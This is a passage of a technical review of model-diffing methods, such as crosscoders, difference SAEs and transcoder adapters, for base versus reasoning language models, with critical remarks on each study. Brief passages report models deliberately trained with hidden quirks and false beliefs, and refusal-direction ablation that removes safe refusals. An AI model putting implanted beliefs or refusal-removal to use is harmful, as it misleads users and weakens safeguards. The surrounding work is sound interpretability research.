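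The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that had been trained to have quirks. Some gave harmful advice well beyond the subject they had been trained on, one had learned false claims about baking cakes, and another had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. A method succeeded if it found at least one feature whose steering effects and most strongly activating passages matched the quirk. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for the design with designated shared features. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

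This is a clear improvement, though the test was fairly generous. The researchers knew what each model had learned and examined the three most model-specific features for each. They counted the liking for cats as a success even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. By default, the crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data where available, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

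Kassem and colleagues also checked whether their method reports false differences by applying it to two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature outside the shared set had nearly the same length in both copies, with ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary text, which changes the weights without adding new behaviour.

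Steering with some of the directions also worked in the original models. The original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but adding the direction for the false baking claims made it agree. A feature can therefore score as specific to the fine-tuned model even though the original model's later layers can already use its direction.

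It's unclear how much of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage would carry over to reasoning models, because DeepSeek-AI's distillation set is much broader than the training in these ten cases. A short run of reinforcement learning on one kind of problem would resemble these cases more closely.

### Training an SAE on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary can be used to represent what changed. *SAE on activation differences*, a two-week project, trained an SAE of this kind with 18,000 features at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explored the idea at about the same time in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*.

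The two-week project looked for tokens where the base and chat models made very different predictions, then estimated which difference features accounted for most of the gap. One feature was linked to roleplay, and subtracting its direction stopped the chat model from playing a character. Another made the model express uncertainty, even about questions with a definite answer. A third mainly suppressed particular wording. Given a simple greeting, a hybrid model with the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2% after steering with this third feature. The write-up describes these findings as preliminary.

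The main drawback for reasoning models is that a difference SAE can't tell a new concept from a rotated one. Suppose both models represent hesitation with a direction of length 1, and reasoning training has rotated it so that the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.85. The difference between them has length

$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.85} \approx 0.55$$

The SAE could learn this difference as a feature that is active whenever the model hesitates, and the passages that activate it most would look just like those of a new hesitation feature. A crosscoder could represent the same change as one shared feature with a different direction in each model. Training both on the same pair of models would help identify such cases.

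## Crosscoders trained on base and reasoning models

Researchers began training crosscoders on reasoning models in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek-AI released its distilled models. They found that base and reasoning models share most features, but that some features for checking and self-correction seem specific to the reasoning model. The evidence for these specific features comes from L1 crosscoders, which often make shared features look specific to one model.

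### Distilled Qwen models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 7B and 14B with their base models. For each pair, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the residual stream halfway through the model. The training text was 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning traces and 200 million tokens of general text. They scored each feature by

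$$\mathrm{NRN}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert_1}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert_1 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_1}$$

where $A$ is the base model, $B$ is the distilled model, and $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a direction's coordinates. As with the $\Delta$ score, 0.5 means equal lengths and 1 means that only the distilled model has the feature.

Most features scored close to 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both extremes. The average score was highest for the 14B model, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the average can rise without any new features. Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had longer activation vectors than the base version, which shifted all the scores towards the chat model. If a distilled model's vectors were 10% longer throughout, every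 shared feature would score about 0.52.

The 14B model's parent was also a general base model, whereas the two smaller models had mathematics-focused parents, which may have needed to change less. This explanation assumes that Baek and Tegmark used the direct parents, but they don't name the base models they used.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 features most specific to the distilled model and the 100 most specific to the base model. The distilled model's features included one for self-reflection, active when a solution broke off with "Wait", and one for verifying calculations.

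To test whether such features affect the output, Baek and Tegmark chose words associated with four kinds of reasoning: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for trying another approach, and "But" and "However" for contrast. They found the features most often active on these words and set those scoring above 0.5 to zero. This sharply reduced the target word's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in the distilled model but hardly changed it in the base model.

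The selection rule partly explains this contrast. A feature with a score of 0.8 has a direction four times as long in the distilled model as in the base model, so ablating it removes a vector four times as long. Removing vectors of equal length from both models would be a fairer test.

Steering with single features could lengthen or shorten the distilled model's reasoning. One feature made the model write an extremely long trace for "What is 5-1?" and check its answer repeatedly. At one point it counted down from 5 to 1 and accepted 1 as the result, so not all of the extra reasoning was useful. A deduction feature had the opposite effect, and the model found the next number in the sequence 16, 32, 48 with much less hesitation. The paper gives only individual examples of both effects, not averages over a set of questions.

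### Base-model features that respond to "wait"

Some of the 100 features most specific to the base model were also active during reasoning. Baek and Tegmark believe these features simply detect the word "wait". They argue that steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more, that the ablation had little effect on the base model, and that it rarely corrects itself anyway.

The ablation doesn't support this explanation, because it removed only features scoring above 0.5 and left the base-specific features untouched. The failed steering is better evidence, but the base model might represent hesitation without its later layers turning that into self-correction. Steering the distilled model with the base model's direction would test this. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for Llama, in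 which a base-model direction induces backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits one shared concept into two model-specific features, would also explain why both groups contain features that respond to "wait". Baek and Tegmark published their study before Minder and colleagues described this problem, and they didn't compare the directions of the features in the two groups. Very similar directions would suggest that the apparent difference between the models is an artifact of the crosscoder.

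### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

Baek and Tegmark selected features by their activity on the word "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at the token before "wait", where the model is about to choose its next word. They trained crosscoders on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and their main results come from one with 32,768 features at layer 15. The paper describes the sparsity penalty as L1 in one place and L2 in another, but the formula is the same as the original crosscoder's, so the same artifacts are likely.

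The team wanted to know how much each feature contributed to $M$, the reasoning model's total probability of writing "wait" in any of four spellings. Ablating every feature separately would take tens of thousands of runs per example, so the team used a linear approximation:

$$\hat{m}_i = f_i\,\big(d_i^R \cdot \nabla_h M\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i^R$ is its direction in the reasoning model, and $\nabla_h M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes as the activation $h$ moves in each direction. A positive value means the feature makes "wait" more likely. The team averaged these values over 620 responses cut off just before the first "wait", then studied the 50 features with the most positive values and the 50 with the most negative.

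Both groups contained many shared features. None of the top 50 was base-only, whereas the bottom 50 included some base-only features and more reasoning-only features than the top 50. Troitskii and colleagues describe and chart this split but don't state the counts in the text. They conclude from it that reasoning training devotes many features to suppressing "wait" as well as promoting it.

The team suggests that the base-only features make "wait" less likely because the base model never learned to write it in such contexts. But the calculation uses each feature's direction in the reasoning model, and a feature with no direction there would have a value of exactly zero. These features must therefore retain some direction in the reasoning model, so they can't literally be base-only.

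The reasoning-only label is also doubtful. Troitskii and colleagues warn that the classification is imperfect and cite the work on crosscoder artifacts, but they don't report using latent scaling to check it. Minder and colleagues found similar artifacts in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, so the problem extends beyond chat models. The crosscoder's weights are public, so other researchers could test these 100 features without training anything new.

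### What steering with these features did

The team steered the reasoning model with all 100 features at ten strengths, using one problem that asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. The steering was strong, since at a strength of 1.5 the added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation.

Adding many of the top features made the model write "wait" over and over, and subtracting them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features contribute directly to the word and may not trigger any particular kind of reasoning. The bottom features had more varied effects, such as making the model return to an earlier approach, express uncertainty or recall irrelevant facts. Adding some of them made the model conclude, while subtracting them made it continue reasoning.

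The team then tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, steering only the first 100 tokens of each answer because steering the whole answer degraded the output. Without steering, the model solved 81 of the problems.

| Feature | Group | Problems solved | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Bottom 50 | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Bottom 50 | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Bottom 50 | 79 | +21% |
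| 31748 | Top 50 | 61 | +45% |

With only 100 problems, the results for the three bottom features are indistinguishable from no change in accuracy. Steering with feature 31748 did reduce accuracy, even though the team chose it because it makes "wait" more likely. Writing "wait" more often doesn't necessarily improve an answer, but such strong steering may have disrupted the model regardless of which feature was used. Steering with random directions of the same length would have helped to test this.

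### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

These two studies cover only distillation, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning. They applied both methods to Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, while distillation trained the models to imitate correct traces from a larger Qwen3 model.

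The team used L1 crosscoders at the middle layer, with the same mixture of R1 traces and general text as Baek and Tegmark. Most features were again shared. Supervised training produced a substantial number of features scoring above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few near either extreme. Yet reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MATH-500 score more, from 26.0% to 77.0%, compared with 68.4% after supervised training. A large gain in reasoning evidently doesn't require many features that score as new in a crosscoder.

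Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback, since supervised training provides a target for every word while reinforcement learning scores only the result. But the supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). Another possible factor is that the crosscoders captured more of the changes from supervised training, because their training text contained R1's traces but none of the responses that the other models wrote during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning runs were short too, at roughly 370 batches of 128 problems.

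Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders at five checkpoints and compared the 50 most model-specific features at each. The lists from different checkpoints overlapped heavily under supervised training, but hardly at all under reinforcement learning until near the end. They infer that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. The evidence is weak, because if hardly any features are model-specific, small random differences could determine which ones reach the top 50. They also point out that features with the same number in separately trained crosscoders needn't correspond, but don't explain how they matched features between checkpoints.

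The team also looked for features behind the improvement on non-mathematical tasks. They took questions that the base model answered wrongly and the reinforcement-learning model answered correctly, then found features that were consistently more active in the reinforcement-learning model, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Strengthening these features corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the base models' wrong answers, depending on the model and task. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already have the necessary knowledge but don't use it.

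The selection of questions makes this result look stronger than it is. The base model got every selected question wrong, so an intervention can only improve its score. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so switching at random to one of the other three would correct about 33% of the answers. The intervention corrected 36.3% for Qwen3-4B. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random features, which would show whether these particular features matter.

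### Shared features can carry new behaviour

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, trained 48 crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Tool use is a narrower skill than long reasoning, but the study directly tests whether new behaviour is confined to model-specific features. Thirty-six of the crosscoders reserved separate blocks of features for each model, a design introduced by Jiralerspong and Bricken.

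Steering the trained model with one feature from its reserved block increased how often it named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. Steering with 38 shared features increased it by 62.5 points. The reserved block therefore concentrated the behaviour in fewer features, but shared features could produce almost the same effect. These figures come from only 40 prompts and the best setting for each group of features.

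The reconstruction results are harder to interpret. Replacing the trained model's activations with reconstructions raised its score from 19% to an average of 50.1%. A faithful reconstruction should have left the score at about 19%, so the crosscoder must have changed the model's behaviour, possibly because half its training samples involved tool use.

The base model's score also rose, from zero to an average of 6.8%, although the model never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues attribute this to tool-use information stored in shared features. If the encoder also received the trained model's activations during this test, as it does in training, the information could have come directly from that model instead.

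### Training text without reasoning traces

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two reasoning models from different families, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to align matching stretches of text.

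GPT-OSS-20B's block contained a feature that made the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals over copyright. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. DeepSeek's block contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. All three features received the maximum exclusivity score in the linear-map check.

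None of the features the researchers highlight is about backtracking or checking, but this doesn't show that the two models reason with the same features. The training text contained no dedicated source of reasoning traces, so little in training would have pushed the crosscoder to learn features specific to them. Features for behaviour common to both reasoning models would also belong in the shared block. The researchers narrowed their search to features whose automatic descriptions seemed worrying, which could have excluded an ordinary feature for checking arithmetic.

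Their other comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, includes only one model trained for long reasoning. Repeating it with Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces in the crosscoder's training text would be a better way to look for reasoning features. It still wouldn't show which features came from reasoning training, because the models differ in almost every other respect.

### How much of the dictionary is shared

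None of the studies gives an exact figure for the share of features that base and reasoning models have in common. Most features are probably shared, because Baek and Tegmark, as well as Shi and colleagues, found a majority across several model sizes and two kinds of training. A more precise estimate would depend heavily on how the crosscoder was trained.

For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK raised the proportion of shared features from 73% to 85% and cut the proportion of chat-only features to 0.2%. If reasoning models behave similarly, the studies that used L1 may have underestimated how many features are shared and greatly overstated how many are new. Crosscoders with reserved blocks can't measure either proportion, because researchers choose the block sizes (5% in Jiralerspong and Bricken's main experiments).

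A high shared percentage is also weak evidence that training changed little. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama and Qwen and examined the 500 features most biased towards each model. More than half of Qwen's 500 missed the cut-off that Minder and colleagues used for model-specific features. If this crosscoder had 131,072 features, like the version with reserved blocks, fewer than 0.2% would count as specific to Qwen. That is about the same as the chat-only share for Gemma, even though different companies trained Llama and Qwen separately.

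Whether an older SAE can be reused depends more on the angle between a shared feature's directions in the two models than on the number of shared features. Baek and Tegmark, Troitskii and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all compare the lengths of the two directions but don't report the angles. They could calculate the angles from their existing crosscoders, though the artifacts of the L1 penalty would still affect which features counted as shared.

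## New features or old features put to new use

Crosscoders and staged retraining are ways of looking for features that only the reasoning model has. But a model can behave very differently without any new features. Reasoning training might create a new direction, change when an existing direction is active, or change how later layers respond to it. Each of these should leave different evidence:

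| What training changed | Old dictionary's reconstruction | Matching with a native dictionary | Direction lengths in a crosscoder | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new direction appeared | Worse on tokens where it is active | No counterpart in the old dictionary | Close to zero in the base model | The direction does nothing specific in the base model |
| An old direction is active at different times | About as good, but with different features active | A counterpart exists | Similar, or two separate features if the tokens barely overlap | Adding the direction to the base model produces the new behaviour |
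| Later layers respond differently | Unchanged at that layer | A counterpart exists and is active on the same tokens | Similar | The direction produces the new behaviour only in the reasoning model |

These are tendencies, and steering results are especially easy to overinterpret. If steering with a direction works in the base model, the model's later layers can respond to that direction, but the model may never activate it on its own. A rotated direction is between new and old, and whether it has a counterpart depends on how similar two directions must be to count as a match.

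The categories also depend on the layer. If layer 12 starts to respond differently to a direction at layer 10, the activations at layer 20 will change and may contain directions that the base model never had there. Old dictionaries could therefore work at layer 10 and fail at layer 20.

### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

The best evidence for a change in later layers comes from Ward and colleagues, who studied backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A model backtracks when it abandons an approach, or doubts an answer it has just reached, and tries something else. GPT-4o marked where this happened in 300 of the model's reasoning traces. The team then ran both the distilled model and its parent, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces, and calculated a direction for each model:

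$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{shortly before backtracking}] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

Here $h$ is the activation at layer 10. The first average covers tokens about 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The second covers comparable positions throughout the traces. Directions computed from these earlier tokens steered the distilled model better than directions computed from the backtracking tokens themselves.

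Adding a direction from either the base model or the distilled model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither direction had this effect in the base model.

This pattern is hard to explain without a change in the later layers. If training had only changed when the direction is active, adding it to the base model should have caused backtracking. If training had only rotated the direction, adding the base model's own version to the base model should have worked. Training may also have rotated the direction somewhat, since the two versions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

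The effect doesn't seem to come from disturbing the model in general. The direction worked much better than several alternatives, including the average activation, random noise, and directions for deduction and for setting up a problem. However, random noise did make "wait" somewhat more common while the text stayed coherent. The base model's direction also doesn't directly raise the score of "wait" or "but" when multiplied by the output matrix. Directions from later layers do, but they steer the model less well.

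The base model's failure to backtrack is less certain than it looks, because the team measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". This count agreed acceptably with human and GPT-4o judgements of reasoning traces, but a base model might express doubt in other words.

It's also unclear what the direction represents. It is active across much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that act together, which would explain why steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at low ones. They studied only one pair of models and present the result mainly as proof that such a direction can exist in a base model.

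### A list of reasoning steps

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that base models can already carry out each kind of reasoning step, and that training mainly teaches them when to use it. To test this, they tried to produce reasoning in a base model without changing its weights, using a reasoning model to decide which kind of step should come next.

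They first used SAEs to get a list of steps. They collected reasoning traces for 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and split them into 430,122 sentences. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained TopK SAEs on these averages. Each SAE had only 5 to 50 features, with three active per sentence, so it worked more like a clustering method than an ordinary dictionary.

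A language model then gave each feature a title and description based on sentences that activated it. Another language model scored the resulting lists of categories on how reliably it could sort sentences into them, how well the sentences fitted, and how distinct the categories were. Ten to twenty categories represented the traces reasonably well. They included restating the problem, numeric computation and "metacognitive self-prompts".

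In the 2026 version of the paper, Venhoff and colleagues checked whether the categories depend on the random seed. Across five SAEs with 15 features each, 93.3% of features matched at a cosine above 0.7, compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for much larger dictionaries. The high rate may mean little, because the team also found that any two directions within one of these small SAEs tended to have a cosine near 1, and almost any pairing would then pass the 0.7 threshold.

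### Steering at chosen moments

For each category, the team optimised a separate steering vector in the base model to make that model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written in sentences of that category. It steered with these vectors rather than the SAE's own directions because the directions that explain the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output. The team also trained one general vector on randomly chosen traces, to capture overall habits such as writing in the first person.

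While the base model generates text, the reasoning model processes the text so far, and its SAE identifies the most active category. The method then adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The first version of the method tried several strengths for the vector and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

These are the first version's scores on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH-500 for the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model, in that order.

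| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K (%) | Gap closed | MATH-500 (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8 / 80.8 / 80.8 | No gain to recover | 66.2 / 68.4 / 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8 / 63.4 / 83.4 | 56% | 27.8 / 29.6 / 79.8 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 65% | 59.1 / 74.6 / 85.7 | 58% |
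| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6 / 94.4 / 94.8 | 82% | 59.4 / 74.6 / 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6 / 94.8 / 96.4 | 58% | 63.4 / 84.4 / 86.4 | 91% |

The GSM8K percentages for the larger Qwen models are not very informative, because the whole gap is only 2 to 4 points. The MATH-500 results are more impressive, especially for QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model, where steering closed 91% of the gap while affecting only 12% of tokens.

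The 2026 version adds models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family (0.5B to 32B parameters), for a total of nine pairs. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled models. The claim that "base models know how to reason" therefore fits models trained by reinforcement learning much better than it fits the distilled models that most interpretability researchers study. This agrees with the crosscoder comparison by Shi and colleagues, in which supervised training on traces produced many more model-specific features than reinforcement learning did.

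The training data may explain part of the difference. The team cut the reasoning models' example traces off at 2,048 tokens, but the distilled models had learned from examples more than twice that length on average. The vectors for the distilled models may therefore have been trained mostly on the early parts of solutions.

### How much depends on timing

The first version includes three controls on the best pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

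| Steering | MATH-500 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 91% |

A single vector that contains no information about which step comes next closes more than half of the gap. Choosing the right category at the right moment adds 6.6 points over choosing it at random. This effect is probably real, but it is less than a third of the 23-point gap, so "thinking models learn when" describes only part of what the experiment found. The control with random vectors may be too easy to beat, because those vectors had a length of one and the trained vectors may have been longer.

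The general vector's success could reflect changes in style and format as much as reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports something similar using a different method, training one SAE per layer on activations pooled from a base model and all its reinforcement-learning checkpoints. The largest changes were in a few late-layer features for solution format, and steering the base model with them recovered most of the accuracy gain. Other features were necessary for reasoning, but adding them as a fixed direction did not reproduce it.

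A more basic objection to Venhoff's conclusion is that the vectors and their timing both come from the reasoning model. The vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's words, and that model also selects the category while the base model generates text. In the 2026 version, a small neural network sets the steering strength, and it too is trained on the reasoning model's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network's first layer alone has about two million weights ($4{,}096 \times 512$). The method trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning does, but it still trains them on reasoning traces.

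Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true, but the reasoning model also supplies information at every steered token. If it chooses among eight candidate tokens at 120 points in a 1,000-token answer, its choices could convey up to 360 bits, at three bits each, which is enough to influence the solution considerably. Applying the same method to a skill the base model is known to lack would be a useful control. If steering produced that skill too, its success with reasoning would be weak evidence that the base model already had the ability to reason.

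The same concern applies to *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), which describes a reasoning trace as a series of switches between hidden states. Reasoning models switched between states in more differentiated patterns than their base models did. Transplanting these patterns into base models improved performance on hard problems, but the patterns again came from the reasoning model.

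Venhoff's and Ward's results agree fairly well on the one pair of models they share, although steering produced reasoning in the base model in Venhoff's study and failed to produce backtracking in Ward's. Venhoff's steering closed only 3% of the MATH-500 gap for Llama-3.1-8B, the same base model that Ward's team couldn't make backtrack. Larger Qwen models may simply need less change in their later layers.

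### Isolating what the MLPs learned

Steering can show that later layers respond differently, but not what changed inside them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for the change directly in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (the feedforward network), which processes each token separately. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. The team trained transcoders to predict only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

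$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{reasoning}}(x)$$

$$T(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The base MLP stays fixed, so the features in $T$ have to represent what fine-tuning changed. Each of the 28 layers has 8,192 features, about 229,000 in total. The rest of the network, including attention and embeddings, comes from the reasoning model.

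Training used about 380 million tokens of reasoning traces from QwQ-32B. The loss compared the combined model's predictions and activations with the reasoning model's, and an L1 penalty kept the features sparse. Another loss term came from passing activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other, so each adapter had to work with the real model's layers as well as with other adapters.

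To see how much the adapters contribute, Hu and colleagues built a hybrid baseline, which is the reasoning model with all its MLPs replaced by the base model's. They then measured how often each version disagreed with the reasoning model about the most likely next token:

| Version | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid baseline | 28.5% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 per layer | 13.6% |
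| Adapters, L0 of 10 per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid baseline with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

Even with an average of one active feature for every ten layers, the hybrid's disagreement falls by about half. The adapters also produce answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recover 50–90% of its accuracy gain. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly leaves a similar accuracy gap, so the gap is probably due to training on traces from QwQ-32B rather than from R1, which the reasoning model learned from.

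These results suggest that the change in the MLPs is much simpler than the MLPs themselves. They are weaker evidence on whether an old dictionary still works, because the adapters leave the base MLPs in place and don't have to reconstruct the whole activation.

### What the new features do

GPT-5-mini sorted 7,000 adapter features, 250 from each layer, based on the passages that activate them most strongly and the words they promote. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% were related to mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% to behaviour typical of reasoning models. About 3% of ordinary MLP neurons were in this last category, in both the base and the reasoning model.

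Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may therefore work more by adding knowledge of particular subjects than by adding mechanisms for reasoning. The evidence is weak. All the passages came from reasoning traces about mathematics, science and code, so many features would inevitably look technical. The classification rules also counted words such as "therefore" as general language. And the number of features in a group doesn't reliably indicate how important the group is, as the team's own study of hesitation shows.

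That study began with a problem from AIME 2025. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". The researchers traced which features and earlier tokens led to this prediction. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote words such as "wait". These depended on few other adapter features, apart from some active only on formatting tokens in the prompt. Neither the answer "70" nor any feature for checking or uncertainty made a meaningful contribution.

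The team then searched all the adapters for both groups. It found 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, which together make up 2.4% of the dictionary. The team defined hesitation features as those with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. Template features are active at fixed positions in the chat template.

| Intervention | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
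|---|---|
| Full adapters | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Both groups removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid baseline plus template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid baseline plus hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid baseline plus both groups | 8.2 |

Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" unsurprisingly made the word rarer, as in Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder ablations. The effect on length is more informative. Removing both groups shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens, while accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than changing these 5,623.

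Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Much of the visible hesitation therefore seems to contribute little to accuracy, at least on easier problems.

The hesitation features also fit Ward's result. Most of their input came from token embeddings through the base model's own MLPs, not from other new features. A new feature can perform a new computation on information the base model already represents, and use it to promote a word the base model can already produce, so neither its input nor its output has to be a new direction.

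However, the inputs to the adapter features had changed to some extent. When the team recomputed each feature's activity, using the reasoning model's activations matched the original activity much better than using the base model's. A moderate rotation could cause this, as could new information from earlier layers.

### What attention leaves unexplained

The adapters don't explain changes in attention, because they always run with the reasoning model's attention blocks. The hybrid baseline shows that these changes aren't enough to produce reasoning without the new MLPs. It averaged 29.4% on the four benchmarks, with answers of about 1,200 tokens. Adding worked examples to the prompt or retraining the normalisation parameters didn't help.

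The changes in attention may still matter. The hybrid combines attention blocks and MLPs that were never trained together, and this mismatch may explain some of its poor performance. The team cut short 31.6% of its responses because they became too repetitive, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model. Testing the reverse combination, with base-model attention and the reasoning model's MLPs, would give a better idea of how much attention matters.

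The account of hesitation also depends on attention. Template features are active on prompt tokens, and MLPs can't pass information between tokens, so these features can influence a "wait" a thousand tokens later only through attention, which the method treats as given. If the reasoning model's attention has learned to pick out signs of a mistake, that change would not appear as an adapter feature.

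### Changes in when features are active

In the *Feature Drift* project, Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mainly makes existing features active in new contexts. Their main causal evidence comes from approximating the refusal direction with 64 features from the base dictionary. The approximation worked much better when they chose the features by their activity in the chat model rather than in the base model.

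Ablating the chat-selected version cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions to about 10%, while ablating the base-selected version left it at about 70%. Adding the chat-selected version made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, compared with under 5% for the base-selected version.

Old dictionary entries can therefore control a behaviour that appeared only after training, if researchers select them by their activity in the trained model. But 64 features left about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, so part of that direction could still be new or rotated. The team intervened only in the chat model, so it did not test whether the base model's later layers would respond in the same way. It also lists reasoning among the behaviours still to be tested.

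Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed small models through training on logic problems and found that the training changed which features dominated in the middle layers but neither added nor removed information about concepts. The study tested for only seven abstractions and read activations at the last token of the prompt, so it would have missed anything that arises within a reasoning trace.

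*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on hard problems can produce new reasoning features. The study grouped mathematics problems by how often a base model solved them in eight attempts, then used reinforcement learning to train separate models on the easy, medium and hard groups. It compared these models using a temporal SAE, which encourages some features to stay stable from one token to the next. The SAE learned its features from layer 16 of a model trained on all the problems and stayed fixed throughout the comparison.

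The study called a feature "emerging" if its ReasonScore rose strongly in one difficulty group but not in the other two. There were 5 such features for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones. However, a fixed SAE can't show that a direction is new, because all 44 features were already in its dictionary. A rising ReasonScore means only that a feature became relatively more active around reasoning words. Showing that the directions were new would require a comparison with the base model's activations.

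More emerging features didn't mean better reasoning, either. Training only on hard problems gave 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for training on the full set. It often strengthened features for superficial patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry, and weakened existing reasoning features. So even a large, specific change in feature activity may not be why a model improves.

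### Present in the model but missing from the dictionary

These results are compatible with the finding that a base-model dictionary contained almost none of the 46 verified reasoning features. That finding came from a search for individual dictionary entries, whereas Ward's team looked for a direction in the activations themselves. A direction can exist in the activations without having its own dictionary entry.

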